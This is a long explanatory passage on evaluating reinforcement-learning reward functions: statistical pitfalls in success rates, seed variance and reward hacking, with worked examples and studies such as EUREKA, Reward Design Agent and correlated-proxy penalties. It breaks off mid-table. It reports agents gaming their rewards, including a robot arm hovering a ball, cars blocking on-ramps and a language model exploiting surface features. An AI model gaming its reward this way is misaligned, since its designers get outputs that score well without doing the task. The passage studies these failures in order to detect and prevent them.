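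In the study, the positions of food and water changed with each new agent but stayed fixed throughout that agent's life, so a participant who saw an agent do well had seen the reward work in only one layout out of twelve. The same problem affects success rates in robotics generally. *OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) cites two robot policies that average above 90% success on LIBERO, a standard set of manipulation tasks. Both scored 0.0% on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the positions of objects and the tasks themselves. These policies learned from demonstrations, not from a reward function, but success on standard LIBERO alone could also mislead someone judging a reward.

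### Sampling error

Even in a single learning context, a success rate from a finite number of rollouts is only an estimate. If a policy's true success rate is p and a designer runs it n times, the measured rate has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a policy succeeds in 95 of 100 rollouts, the standard error of its success rate is 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 89% to 98%. With 950 successes in 1,000 rollouts, the interval narrows to about 93% to 96%.

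With a fixed pass mark, chance largely determines whether a policy near the threshold passes. Song and colleagues accept a reward if its policy succeeds in more than 95 of 100 runs. A policy with a true success rate of exactly 95% would pass that test about 44% of the time.

Samples are usually smaller on physical robots. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of robot manipulation often consist of 10 to 60 trials, and that researchers often don't report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with any true success rate from about 60% to 98%.

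### Picking the best of many

Automated reward design also inflates success rates, because it tests many candidates and reports the best. Suppose a search produces 80 reward functions, as one EUREKA search does, and every one of them leads to a policy with a true success rate of 50%. If each policy is tested on 100 rollouts, the measured rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 80 such measurements is on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best measured success rate will be about 62%, even though that reward function is no better than the other 79.

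The simplest remedy is to run the winning policy again. A fresh batch of 100 rollouts will give 50% on average, because the luck that produced the 62% doesn't carry over.

Training also involves luck. Suppose the 80 rewards are still equally good, but the true success rates of the policies they train vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points, even between runs on the same reward. The combined standard deviation is then √(5² + 10²), or about 11 points, and the highest measured success rate will be about 77%. In fresh rollouts, that policy will still succeed about 72% of the time, because it really is better than average. To find out that its reward is no better than the others, the designer has to train new policies on it, and these will average 50%.

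A designer who wants to use the winning policy only needs to test it on fresh rollouts. Recommending the reward to others requires new training runs with new *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. EUREKA's final comparison meets this requirement because it uses five new policies for each winning reward.

In practice, candidate rewards are rarely equally good. When most fail completely and a few work, as in the ball-pushing and hovering tasks, the selection effect is small compared with the true differences between them. It matters most late in a search, when the remaining candidates are similarly good and each round improves the score by only a few points.

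### How much depends on the seed?

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, measured the influence of reward and seed separately. For each of four tasks they took five reward functions written by a language model and trained a policy on each with five different seeds, always using PPO. From the 25 results they estimated how much of the variation came from the choice of reward and how much from the seed:

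| Task | Reward function | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey: fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor: a harder search for a key | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher: touch a target with a two-jointed arm | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper: hop forward on one leg | 7% | 30% | 63% |

The remainder is due to chance and to particular rewards suiting particular seeds. The results are success rates for the first two tasks and average rewards for the other two. The estimates are rough. On KeyCorridor, for example, the share due to the reward could be anything from 0% to 90%.

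Designers can learn a lot about a reward from one training run on DoorKey. When Wang and colleagues trained policies there on a single reward with ten seeds, the success rates had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 points for ten different rewards with one seed. Designers can learn very little from one run on Hopper. They can't know in advance which kind of task they have, so they have to repeat at least a few training runs to find out.

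A success rate averaged over a few seeds can be misleading. On KeyCorridor, Wang and colleagues had a language model revise its reward up to three times after short trial runs, and this procedure averaged 86.7% success over ten seeds. In batches of three or five seeds that they ran for other experiments, nominally the same procedure averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. The language model wrote new rewards for each batch, so the differences reflect chance in both the rewards it wrote and the training on them.

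They also had the language model write three rewards, tested each in a trial run of 500 episodes, and then trained a new policy from scratch on the best one. On DoorKey, this raised the success rate from 58.3% for a single reward to 92.3%. Since the final figure comes from the new policy, a lucky trial run could not inflate it. Picking the best of several candidates is therefore a good way to find a reward, provided that the trial score used to choose it is not reported as the final result.

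A designer has to train with at least one other algorithm, not just new seeds, to protect against overfitting a reward function to one algorithm. Few studies do this. Wang and colleagues used only PPO and acknowledge that some of the failures they attribute to rewards may come from how those rewards interact with PPO.

### Stopping a test early

These repetitions take time, so it helps to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. But with an ordinary statistical test, a tester who checks the result after every trial and stops at the first significant difference will find differences that don't exist far more often than the nominal 5% of the time.

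Snyder and colleagues developed a sequential test, N-SCORE, that allows such checks. It works like a gambler who bets that a new policy is better than an old one. The gambler starts with a stake of X = 1, and after each pair of trials, one per policy, the stake changes to

X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ is the new policy's score in the trial, r₀ is the old policy's score, and ξ is a fraction between 0 and 1 that the test fixes before each pair. Suppose ξ is always 0.5 and the scores are 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then the stake grows by half when only the new policy succeeds, halves when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same.

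If the new policy is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare the new policy better once the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, however often they check the results. In the example, eight wins without a loss are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. The real test adjusts ξ as results come in. On data from more than 4,500 trials on physical robots and 2,000 in simulation, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size.

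N-SCORE compares policies, so it cannot by itself show that one reward is better than another. But it works with any score between 0 and 1, so a designer could treat each training run as one trial and the resulting success rate as its score. The test would then compare the rewards within one learning context. Each trial would require a full training run, which makes stopping the test early more valuable.

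### Rules for counting success

Researchers who use the same reward, algorithm and seeds can report different success rates if they define success differently. Some count a run as a success if the robot reaches the goal at any moment, as in the quadcopter's hovering test, and others only if the robot is at the goal when the run ends. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on rewards that a model produced from video. When they compared the model's estimate of success with true success, they measured true success by the highest ground-truth reward in each run, so losing progress before the end did not lower a robot's score.

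Researchers also differ in which checkpoint (a saved copy of the network) they test. Some use the last one and others, like Ma and colleagues, use the best. Choosing the best hides any late decline, and it overstates the success rate even when the policy isn't changing. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80% and each is tested on 100 rollouts, the highest measured rate will be about 86% on average.

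A third difference is the stage of training at which success is measured. Wang and colleagues report the success rate over the last 100 training episodes, when the policy still chooses some actions at random to explore. Booth and colleagues add up the task metric over all of training, which favours rewards that produce fast learning over rewards that produce a better final policy. Ranking rewards by final success might have given results that were more stable across learning contexts than those Booth and colleagues found.

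Averages over seeds can also be misleading. The 58.3% average on DoorKey has a standard deviation of 47.3 points, close to the maximum possible for that average. Most of the rewards behind it produced policies that almost always succeeded or almost always failed, and hardly any produced a policy that succeeded about 58% of the time.

Finally, the program that counts successes can be wrong. Wang and colleagues corrected how they count successes in LavaGap, a task in which an agent has to cross a small room through a gap in a strip of lava. They don't explain what had gone wrong, but a program could, for example, count every run that ends before time runs out as a success, including those in which the agent falls into the lava.

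With the corrected count, policies trained on the plain reward for reaching the goal succeeded in 64.4% of runs, and those trained on a hand-written shaped reward in 63.1%. The success rate was 38.2% with the language model's first rewards, 54.4% with its revised rewards, and 52.3% with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. None of the added rewards improved on the plain reward, and the language model's rewards lowered the success rate. This conclusion depends entirely on the program that decides which runs count as successes.

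### If the set-up never changes

A designer could reply that most of this doesn't matter. A company that trains one robot with one algorithm in one simulator needs a reward that works there, even if the same reward fails with A2C. Ma and colleagues' definition of the reward design problem reflects this view, since it fixes the learning algorithm and the world model in advance. On this view, a reward is a tool for producing a policy, and overfitting it to the set-up is good tuning.

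This is right about the algorithm and its settings. But sampling error and the selection effect remain, since both occur within a single set-up, and a designer can rarely hold the environment fixed. The people who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty had one task and could choose their algorithm, and more than half of their rewards still failed when the food was far from the water.

Set-ups also change more often than the reply assumes. Wang and colleagues found that lengthening training from 1,000 to 1,600 episodes raised the average return with Hopper's standard reward from 453 to 882. None of the other rewards they tried got above 549 at 1,000 episodes. A designer who stopped there would have blamed the reward for a problem that more training solved. A reward tuned before the algorithm's settings may also no longer suit the final settings, so Booth and colleagues suggest that searching for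 both together could work better.

The reply fails completely for rewards that other people will use. Researchers often compare algorithms by training them on the same published reward. If somebody tuned that reward with one of the algorithms, the comparison favours that algorithm. Tuning an algorithm to suit one reward can also bias a comparison between rewards. Song and colleagues tuned PPO's settings to suit the human-written rewards, which gave those rewards an advantage over GPT-4's.

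Booth and colleagues therefore recommend that designers define two versions of the reward. One defines the task and stays the same in every comparison. The other is for training, and designers can adjust it to each algorithm like any other setting. They can overfit this version freely because nobody uses it to measure success.

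## When does optimising the trained reward stop serving the task?

Longer training nearly doubled the average return with Hopper's standard reward, but with some other rewards it makes a policy worse at its task. After some point, the policy keeps collecting more reward at the expense of success. This is called reward hacking, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once it becomes a target.

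### The hovering arm

Suppose the ball-pushing arm still earns a reward for closeness at each step, with a limit of 200 steps, but now also gets a bonus of 100 for sinking the ball, which ends the run. An arm that sinks the ball at step 50 earns about 25 on the way plus the bonus, or 125 in total. An arm that also takes 50 steps to get the ball near the hole, but then holds it just short at a closeness of 0.9 for the remaining 150 steps, earns about 25 + 150 × 0.9 = 160 without sinking it.

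Suppose that every run ends in one of three ways: the ball stays far away (a return of 20), drops in at step 50 (125), or hovers from step 50 (160). Training might then go like this:

| Stage of training | Far away | Drops in | Hovers | Average return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20 | 0% |
| One quarter | 40% | 55% | 5% | 85 | 55% |
| Half | 5% | 80% | 15% | 125 | 80% |
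| Three quarters | 0% | 40% | 60% | 146 | 40% |
| End | 0% | 5% | 95% | 158 | 5% |

Halfway through training, the arm is good at moving the ball but not at stopping it, so most balls roll in. Then it learns to stop them. The average return rises throughout.

To reverse the order, the bonus B has to exceed what the arm gives up by ending the run. If it sinks the ball at step t, it gives up 0.9 for each remaining step, so the condition is

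B > 0.9 × (200 − t)

If the arm can sink the ball at step 50, the bonus has to exceed 135. An arm that can sink it at step 10 gives up more reward by doing so, so the bonus has to exceed 171. A bonus of 140 would therefore be large enough for the slower arm but not for the faster one. A bonus of 200 is always enough, because closeness never exceeds 1.

These sums leave out discounting. With γ = 0.99, the 150 rewards that the arm gives up by finishing at step 50 are worth about 69 at that moment, so a bonus of 100 is enough to make finishing the better choice. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 125, and a bonus of 100 is too small. Changing the discount factor alone can therefore make hovering the better choice.

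Another remedy is to subtract 1 from the reward at every step. Hovering then costs 0.1 per step, and sinking the ball stops the loss. If all runs had the same length, subtracting a constant would change nothing, but here the policy influences how long a run lasts. The risk is that the arm learns to end the run by any available means, such as knocking the ball off the table. (Potential-based shaping avoids both problems.)

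An arm with a clock could do even better by hovering until the last moment and then sinking the ball, for a return of about 260 and a perfect success rate. Song and colleagues' arm observes only positions and the ball's velocity, so it cannot time its push this way.

In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, trace many such failures to designers who misjudge how small rewards add up over a run.

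### Can a reward be safe to optimise?

A designer might hope for a reward with which this cannot happen. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when one exists. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the rewards are *unhackable*. Ties don't count as disagreement. For the arm, the first reward could be closeness plus the bonus, and the second a plain 1 for sinking the ball. The pair is hackable, with sinking as π and hovering as π′.

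The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A trained reward that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no set of rooms scores higher than another on this reward while being worth less to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

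The first reward is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, the trained reward can rank two policies in the wrong order. A policy that cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, has an expected reward of 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the owner. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen has an expected reward of only 0.5 but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

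Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the normal situation. Under the conditions of their theorem, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same return, or if both rank all policies identically, as they do after potential-based shaping. The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, at least two actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The set of policies must also contain an open set, roughly a policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities.

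The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and F(s, a), the policy's *visit count*, is the discounted number of times it takes that action in that state. If the policy can shift its visit counts in every possible direction, some small shift will raise one return and lower the other, unless exactly the same shifts raise both returns. The theorem also covers the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best trained return, however narrow the margin, so considering only good policies doesn't remove the conflict.

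For a finite list of policies, Skalse and colleagues reach the more hopeful result that every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable partner that isn't equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a return can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so two non-trivial rewards agree on every comparison or on none. The result offers little reassurance in robotics, because algorithms such as PPO adjust action probabilities continuously instead of choosing from a finite list.

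The same work extends the theory to simulators. A simulator with slightly wrong physics can rank two policies in the wrong order even if the reward is perfect, and on large sets of policies such reversals are essentially unavoidable. A success rate from a simulator can therefore mislead in the same way as a return.

These results depend on a very strict definition of hackability. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely training is to find either policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that a robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would undervalue this. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Since almost every practical reward is hackable, a designer can't use hackability to choose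 between two of them.

### Why success rises before it falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same visit counts to explain why training typically helps at first and then harms. They compare a trained reward with a true reward, which here can stand for the task metric.

A policy's visit counts form a list of numbers, so every policy corresponds to a point in space. A world with two states and two actions has four visit counts, but the rules of the world leave only two of them free to vary, so the possible points fill a polygon. In larger worlds they fill the many-dimensional equivalent, a convex shape with flat faces. The corners correspond to policies that never act at random.

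A reward is a direction in this space. The return rises at a constant rate as a point moves in that direction, and the best policy is the corner farthest along it. If the trained and true rewards point in the same direction, they rank all policies the same way. Otherwise they differ by an angle θ.

Training starts at a point inside the figure and moves it roughly in the direction that raises the trained return fastest. At first the point moves straight along the trained reward, and the true return also rises as long as θ is less than 90°. Eventually the point reaches a wall and slides along it in the direction that still raises the trained return, which may lower the true return.

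Suppose the trained reward points straight up and the true reward leans 40° to the right, each with a length of 1. Moving the policy's point up one unit adds 1 to the trained return and cos 40°, or 0.77, to the true return. Then the point hits a ceiling that slopes upwards to the left at 20°. Moving one unit up along the ceiling still adds sin 20°, or 0.34, to the trained return, but the true return falls by 0.34. If the true reward leaned only 10° to the right, the true return would keep rising along the ceiling, by 0.17 per unit.

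The true return can start to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the trained reward and a line perpendicular to the wall. In the example, these angles are 40° and 20°. As the point moves from wall to wall, it gains less and less trained return per unit of movement, which means the second angle keeps shrinking. A fall therefore becomes more likely as training continues.

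Early in training, the hovering arm improves both its return and its success rate by bringing the ball closer to the hole. Once it reliably gets the ball to the hole, it can raise its return further only by keeping the ball out.

To measure the damage, Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They then increase the *optimisation pressure* λ from 0, which gives a random policy, to 1, which gives the best policy for the trained reward. The *normalised drop height* is

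NDH = J₀(π₁) − max J₀(π_λ)

where J₀ is the true return, π_λ is the policy at pressure λ, and the maximum is over all values of λ. The result is zero or negative, and its size is the drop. If the true return peaks at 0.8 and ends at 0.5, the drop is 0.3.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small grids, cliffs, trees and randomly generated worlds. For each environment, they drew two rewards at random and set some of their values to zero. They used one as the true reward and ten mixtures of the two as trained rewards. In 19.3% of runs, the true reward dropped as the policy was optimised further for the trained reward.

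The 19.3% comes from random rewards, so it is not the probability that an engineer's reward will go wrong. An engineer tries to describe the task, which should make the angle smaller than it is between random rewards. But engineers also tend to use terms such as closeness, which keep adding reward when the job is almost done. The 19.3% also includes negligible drops.

### Stopping before the fall

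The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop training. Suppose the designer doesn't know the true reward but is confident that it lies within an angle θ of the trained one. Training should stop as soon as

(gain in trained return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the trained reward)

where the distance is between the old and new visit counts. In the example, the trained reward has length 1 and the gain per unit of distance is 1 at first and 0.34 along the ceiling. With θ = 40°, the threshold is 0.64, so training stops at the ceiling. With θ = 10°, the threshold is only 0.17 and training continues, which is right in that case because the true return is still rising.

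When Karwowski and colleagues applied the rule with the correct angle, it prevented a drop in every run. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle might fall, even if nearly all the others would still rise. The guarantee no longer holds if the true reward lies outside the assumed angle.

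Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use information theory to reach a related conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable optimiser of a fixed reward does worse than a policy chosen in complete ignorance, unless the reward contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, there is a reward with which a suitably limited optimiser does better than the ignorant policy. They call this "Goldilocks' Law", but it doesn't specify how much optimisation is right. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is unrealistic for a task involving a ball and a hole.

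A designer with a success condition has a simpler option than any of these rules: measure success during training and see whether it falls.

### More capable agents

We can learn little from random rewards in small worlds about the rewards that a person might plausibly write. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) therefore wrote nine flawed rewards for four environments, including simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment. They also wrote a true reward for each environment, then varied the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

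Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards and found that more capable agents often had a higher trained return and a lower true return than less capable ones. Five of the nine rewards led to hacking, but this is not a typical failure rate, because the researchers chose the flaws deliberately. In four cases, the true return fell abruptly when the agents' capability passed some threshold, so the fall was hard to predict from weaker agents' results.

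Automated reward design can require testing hundreds of candidate rewards, which makes small networks and short training runs tempting. The reward that gives the highest success rate under those conditions may fail when a larger network trains on it for longer, just as a bonus of 140 works only while the arm is slow.

The true return sometimes stays flat instead of falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained for legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the trained reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. A designer who watched only for a decline would have missed that the training was useless.

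Whether the true reward levels off or falls depends partly on how extreme the errors in the trained reward can be. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if the difference between the trained reward and the goal has heavier tails (more frequent extreme values) than the goal, the highest scores increasingly reflect errors. Further optimisation then achieves nothing, and if the tails are heavier still, it does harm.

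### Good correlation, bad optimum

Designers often check a reward by looking at whether higher rewards go with better results in typical behaviour. A reward can pass this check and still be misleading. Suppose an existing policy for the arm leaves the ball far away in 49% of runs, sinks it in 50%, and leaves it hovering in 1%, with returns of 20, 125 and 160 respectively, as before. The correlation between return and success is 0.97, but the hovering runs have the highest return and all fail.

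In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a reasonable trained reward correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for such a reward has a lower true return than the reference policy.

Their traffic simulation, which Pan and colleagues had used earlier, shows how the correlation breaks down. A few self-driving cars share the road with simulated human drivers. The goal is short commutes, and the trained reward is average speed. In normal driving, higher speeds mean shorter commutes. But the trained cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so the correlation in normal driving contained no information about the effect of doing so.

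Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy is to penalise the policy for entering situations that the reference policy rarely visits. Training maximises

J(π) − λ√χ²  with  λ = σ√(1 − r²)

Here J(π) is the trained return, r is the correlation, and σ is the standard deviation of the trained reward under the reference policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the reference policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does something the reference policy seldom does.

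If each run of the arm counts as a single step, σ is about 53 and λ about 14. The reference policy sinks the ball half the time, so a policy that always sinks it has χ² = 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 and scores 125 − 14 = 111. The reference policy hovers 1% of the time, so a policy that always hovers has χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99 and scores only 160 − 138 = 22. The penalty reverses the order of the two policies without any change to the bonus.

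Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. The figures are true returns, and higher is better:

| Environment | Reference policy | Trained without penalty | Trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin treatment | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

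In all five environments, training with the penalty improved on the reference policy, while training without it gave a worse result than the reference policy.

These results use the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true return. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) object in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that designers can't do this when they don't know the true reward. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation, which improves the worst case. The objection is weaker when the designer has a task metric, because they can use the success rate to choose the penalty strength.

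Finding a suitable reference policy is a larger obstacle in robotics. For a new task, the only policy available may move at random and almost never succeed, and an arm kept close to it would learn nothing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use the reference policy for comparison instead. People compare its runs with those of the trained policy, and an algorithm learns a correction to the reward from their choices. In the environments of Pan and colleagues, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. For the hovering arm, a correction that applied only near the hole might be enough.

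### Success over the whole of training

The success rate shows the gap between the trained reward and the task because it doesn't depend on the reward. By the end of training, the hovering arm has the highest average return in the table, 158, so a designer who saw only the return would think training had gone well, even though the success rate is 5%.

This works only if the designer tests the final policy rather than the best snapshot, which EUREKA uses in its final comparison. For the hovering arm, the best snapshot comes halfway through training and has a success rate of 80%. Selecting it amounts to early stopping based on the task metric. This is a sensible way to get a usable policy, and it avoids the heavy losses of Karwowski and colleagues' cautious rule. But the 80% is misleading as a measure of the reward, because anyone who trains on the same reward for twice as long will end up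 with an arm that hovers.

Researchers should therefore report both the success rate and the return throughout training. If success falls while the return keeps rising, the reward is at fault. If both fall, unstable training is the more likely cause, and a different learning rate may help. A rising return with a success rate stuck at zero is harder to interpret. The arm may still be learning to reach the ball, or it may have learned to hover before it ever sank a ball. Watching a few runs is the quickest way to find out.

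The curve should also extend well beyond the point where success peaks. If training had stopped halfway, the hovering arm's success rate would have risen from 0% to 55% to 80%, as it would with a good reward. Pan and colleagues found sudden drops, so it is also worth repeating the test with a larger network before recommending the reward.

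## What does the success rate miss when the success condition is incomplete?

The hovering arm's success rate fell to 5%, so anyone who measured it would notice the problem. But when a policy exploits a gap in the success condition itself, the success rate stays high. For example, if a designer wants a humanoid robot to push a package carefully to its destination and the robot throws it there instead, every accurate throw still counts as a success.

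### A package that flies

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, stay in contact with it and push it to a goal. The task comes from HumanoidBench, a public set of humanoid tasks. Its success check measures only the horizontal distance between the package and the goal. If this distance is below 10 centimetres, the check returns true and the run ends.

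The check ignores the package's height and speed, and everything the robot does. A package that flies over the goal at head height counts as a success, and the run ends before it lands. Although the package is an 80-centimetre cube, it weighs only about 2.6 kilograms, so it is also easy to throw. When Lee and colleagues ran EUREKA on the task, the robot trained with its rewards threw the package and had a success rate of 95%.

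### Reward Design Agent

To avoid such results, Lee and colleagues changed the reward design problem in one place. They replaced the fitness function with a score S that compares a policy's behaviour with an instruction I:

R* = argmax over R of S(L(E, R), I)

Here L(E, R) is the policy that the learning algorithm L produces in environment E with reward R. Reward Design Agent (RDA) searches for this reward with GPT-5, which accepts images as well as text.

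GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks, seven for the package. It then writes several reward functions as code, each a weighted sum of terms for the subtasks, and soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, trains a policy on each. GPT-5 scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, with written reasons, based on images from three runs of every policy and the values of the reward terms. The reward with the highest average score goes into the next round, where GPT-5 may reword one subtask and then revises the code. A search has five rounds.

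In one round on the package task, the humanoid leaned its torso against the box to push it. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and concluded that the reward for moving the box outweighed the reward for touching it. It reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. In the code, it multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so pushing with the torso earned almost no reward.

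Lee and colleagues compared RDA with three baselines: the success check used as a sparse reward, the benchmark's hand-written dense reward, and EUREKA. They gave EUREKA the same language model, instructions and number of candidates as RDA. The main difference was that EUREKA received only numerical feedback.

To measure *alignment*, Lee and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, rate five videos of each policy from 1 to 5 for how accurately the robot followed the instruction. They chose GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 might have favoured its own work. GPT-4.1 rated each video four times, which gave 60 ratings per task across three training seeds. Lee and colleagues averaged these ratings and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

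### Results on the humanoid tasks

| Task | Success, EUREKA | Success, RDA | Alignment, EUREKA | Alignment, RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object | 80% | 67% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Delivering a package | 95% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Opening a door and leaving | 0% | 0% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Basketball layup | 33% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Average | 52% | 42% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The hand-written rewards did far worse, with an average success rate of 5% and an alignment of 0.16.

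The package task is the clearest case. Policies trained on either system's reward succeed almost every time, but RDA's alignment score is more than twice as high. Within two rounds, RDA reached a 100% success rate, but its alignment was only 0.30 because the robot was still shoving the box with its torso. Alignment then rose to 0.68 over the remaining rounds. A search guided by the success rate would have had nothing left to improve after the second round.

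The average alignment scores are less convincing. RDA's basketball policies never succeeded, yet GPT-4.1 gave them a perfect score, although its instructions reserved the top two marks for videos in which the robot achieves the goal. Lee and colleagues report that rewards for catching the ball kept the robot from learning to throw it. Basketball accounts for more than half of the difference in average alignment between RDA and EUREKA. Without it, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for EUREKA.

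The success rates are also rough because each task has only three seeds. A rate of 33% or 67% probably means one or two of the three training runs worked. If so, a single lucky basketball run explains most of EUREKA's lead in average success.

The alignment scores don't quite match their description either. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.2 the lowest possible score, but many scores are lower. All 64 scores for individual tasks also match multiples of 1/24 after rounding, which would be a strange coincidence if each were an average of 60 ratings. The scores may be based on fewer or coarser ratings.

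None of this changes the finding about the package, since the images show the robot throwing it. But whether throwing is a fault depends on what the designer wants. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own. A designer who only wanted the package to reach the goal would not object to the throw.

### When success is enough

On 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill, another public benchmark, the difference was small. EUREKA's rewards averaged 87% success and an alignment of 0.87, and RDA's averaged 90% and 0.95. Both systems got the maximum alignment score on half of the tasks.

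Two tasks account for most of the remaining difference. One is plugging in a charger, where EUREKA's policies never succeeded, so the problem was also visible in the success rate. The other is lifting a peg upright, where EUREKA's policies always succeeded but had an alignment score of 0.46. This is the only tabletop task with both a perfect success rate and a low alignment score.

Lee and colleagues attribute the contrast to the length and complexity of the tasks. Physical constraints probably matter too. A charger counts as plugged in only if it is within 5 millimetres and about 11 degrees of its final position, which an arm can't achieve by throwing it. The package has to cross about two metres of open floor and end up within 10 centimetres of its target, so a robot can succeed by kicking, throwing or shoving it.

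The instructions also differ. For the tabletop tasks, Lee and colleagues used the benchmark's official descriptions. The charger description covers picking up the charger and inserting it, then restates the success condition in words. A policy that succeeds has therefore followed nearly all of the instruction, whereas the package instruction also specifies how the robot should move the package. Because task length and instruction detail changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. It does suggest that success rate is enough when the designer cares mainly about the end state and there are few ways to reach it.

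### The missing factor

If a run can only be what the designer intended when it succeeds, then

P(intended) = P(success) × P(intended | success)

where the last term is the share of successful runs that the designer would approve of. The success rate estimates the first factor and contains no information about the second.

Suppose that a policy trained on reward A delivers the package in 96% of runs but throws it in 40% of those. A policy trained on reward B delivers it in 90% of runs and throws it in 2% of those. If throwing is the only fault, the rates of intended behaviour are

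A: 0.96 × 0.60 = 0.576

B: 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.882

A designer who compares success rates would pick A, even though B's policy does what the designer wants in about 88% of runs and A's does in about 58%. A would be the better choice only if its policy threw the package in at most 8% of its successful runs.

Success rates become less informative as they rise. A policy with a 90% success rate succeeds nine times as often as one with 10%, and other differences in how the two behave will rarely outweigh that. If two policies both succeed at least 90% of the time, one succeeds at most 1.11 times as often as the other, so a modest difference in how they otherwise behave can reverse their ranking. Success rate is therefore most useful early on, when many rewards fail completely.

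A designer can estimate the second factor by watching successful runs. If A's policy throws the package in 40% of its successful runs, the chance of seeing no throw in ten of them is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. B's throws are rarer, so the designer would have to watch about 150 successful runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

The formula needs another term if failed runs can be acceptable:

P(failure) × P(intended | failure)

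In one of RDA's early runs, the box stopped very close to the goal but never came within the required 10 centimetres, so the run counted as a failure. Some designers would have been satisfied with its final position.

### Searching harder for the wrong thing

Automated reward design makes the problem worse. Suppose that one reward in ten leads to a policy like A's, which often throws, and the other nine lead to policies like B's. Somebody who tries a single reward gets a thrower 10% of the time. A search that tests n rewards and keeps the one with the highest success rate gets a thrower whenever the batch contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If the search measures success rates exactly, the results are:

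| Rewards tested | Chance of picking a thrower | Average success rate | Average rate of intended behaviour |
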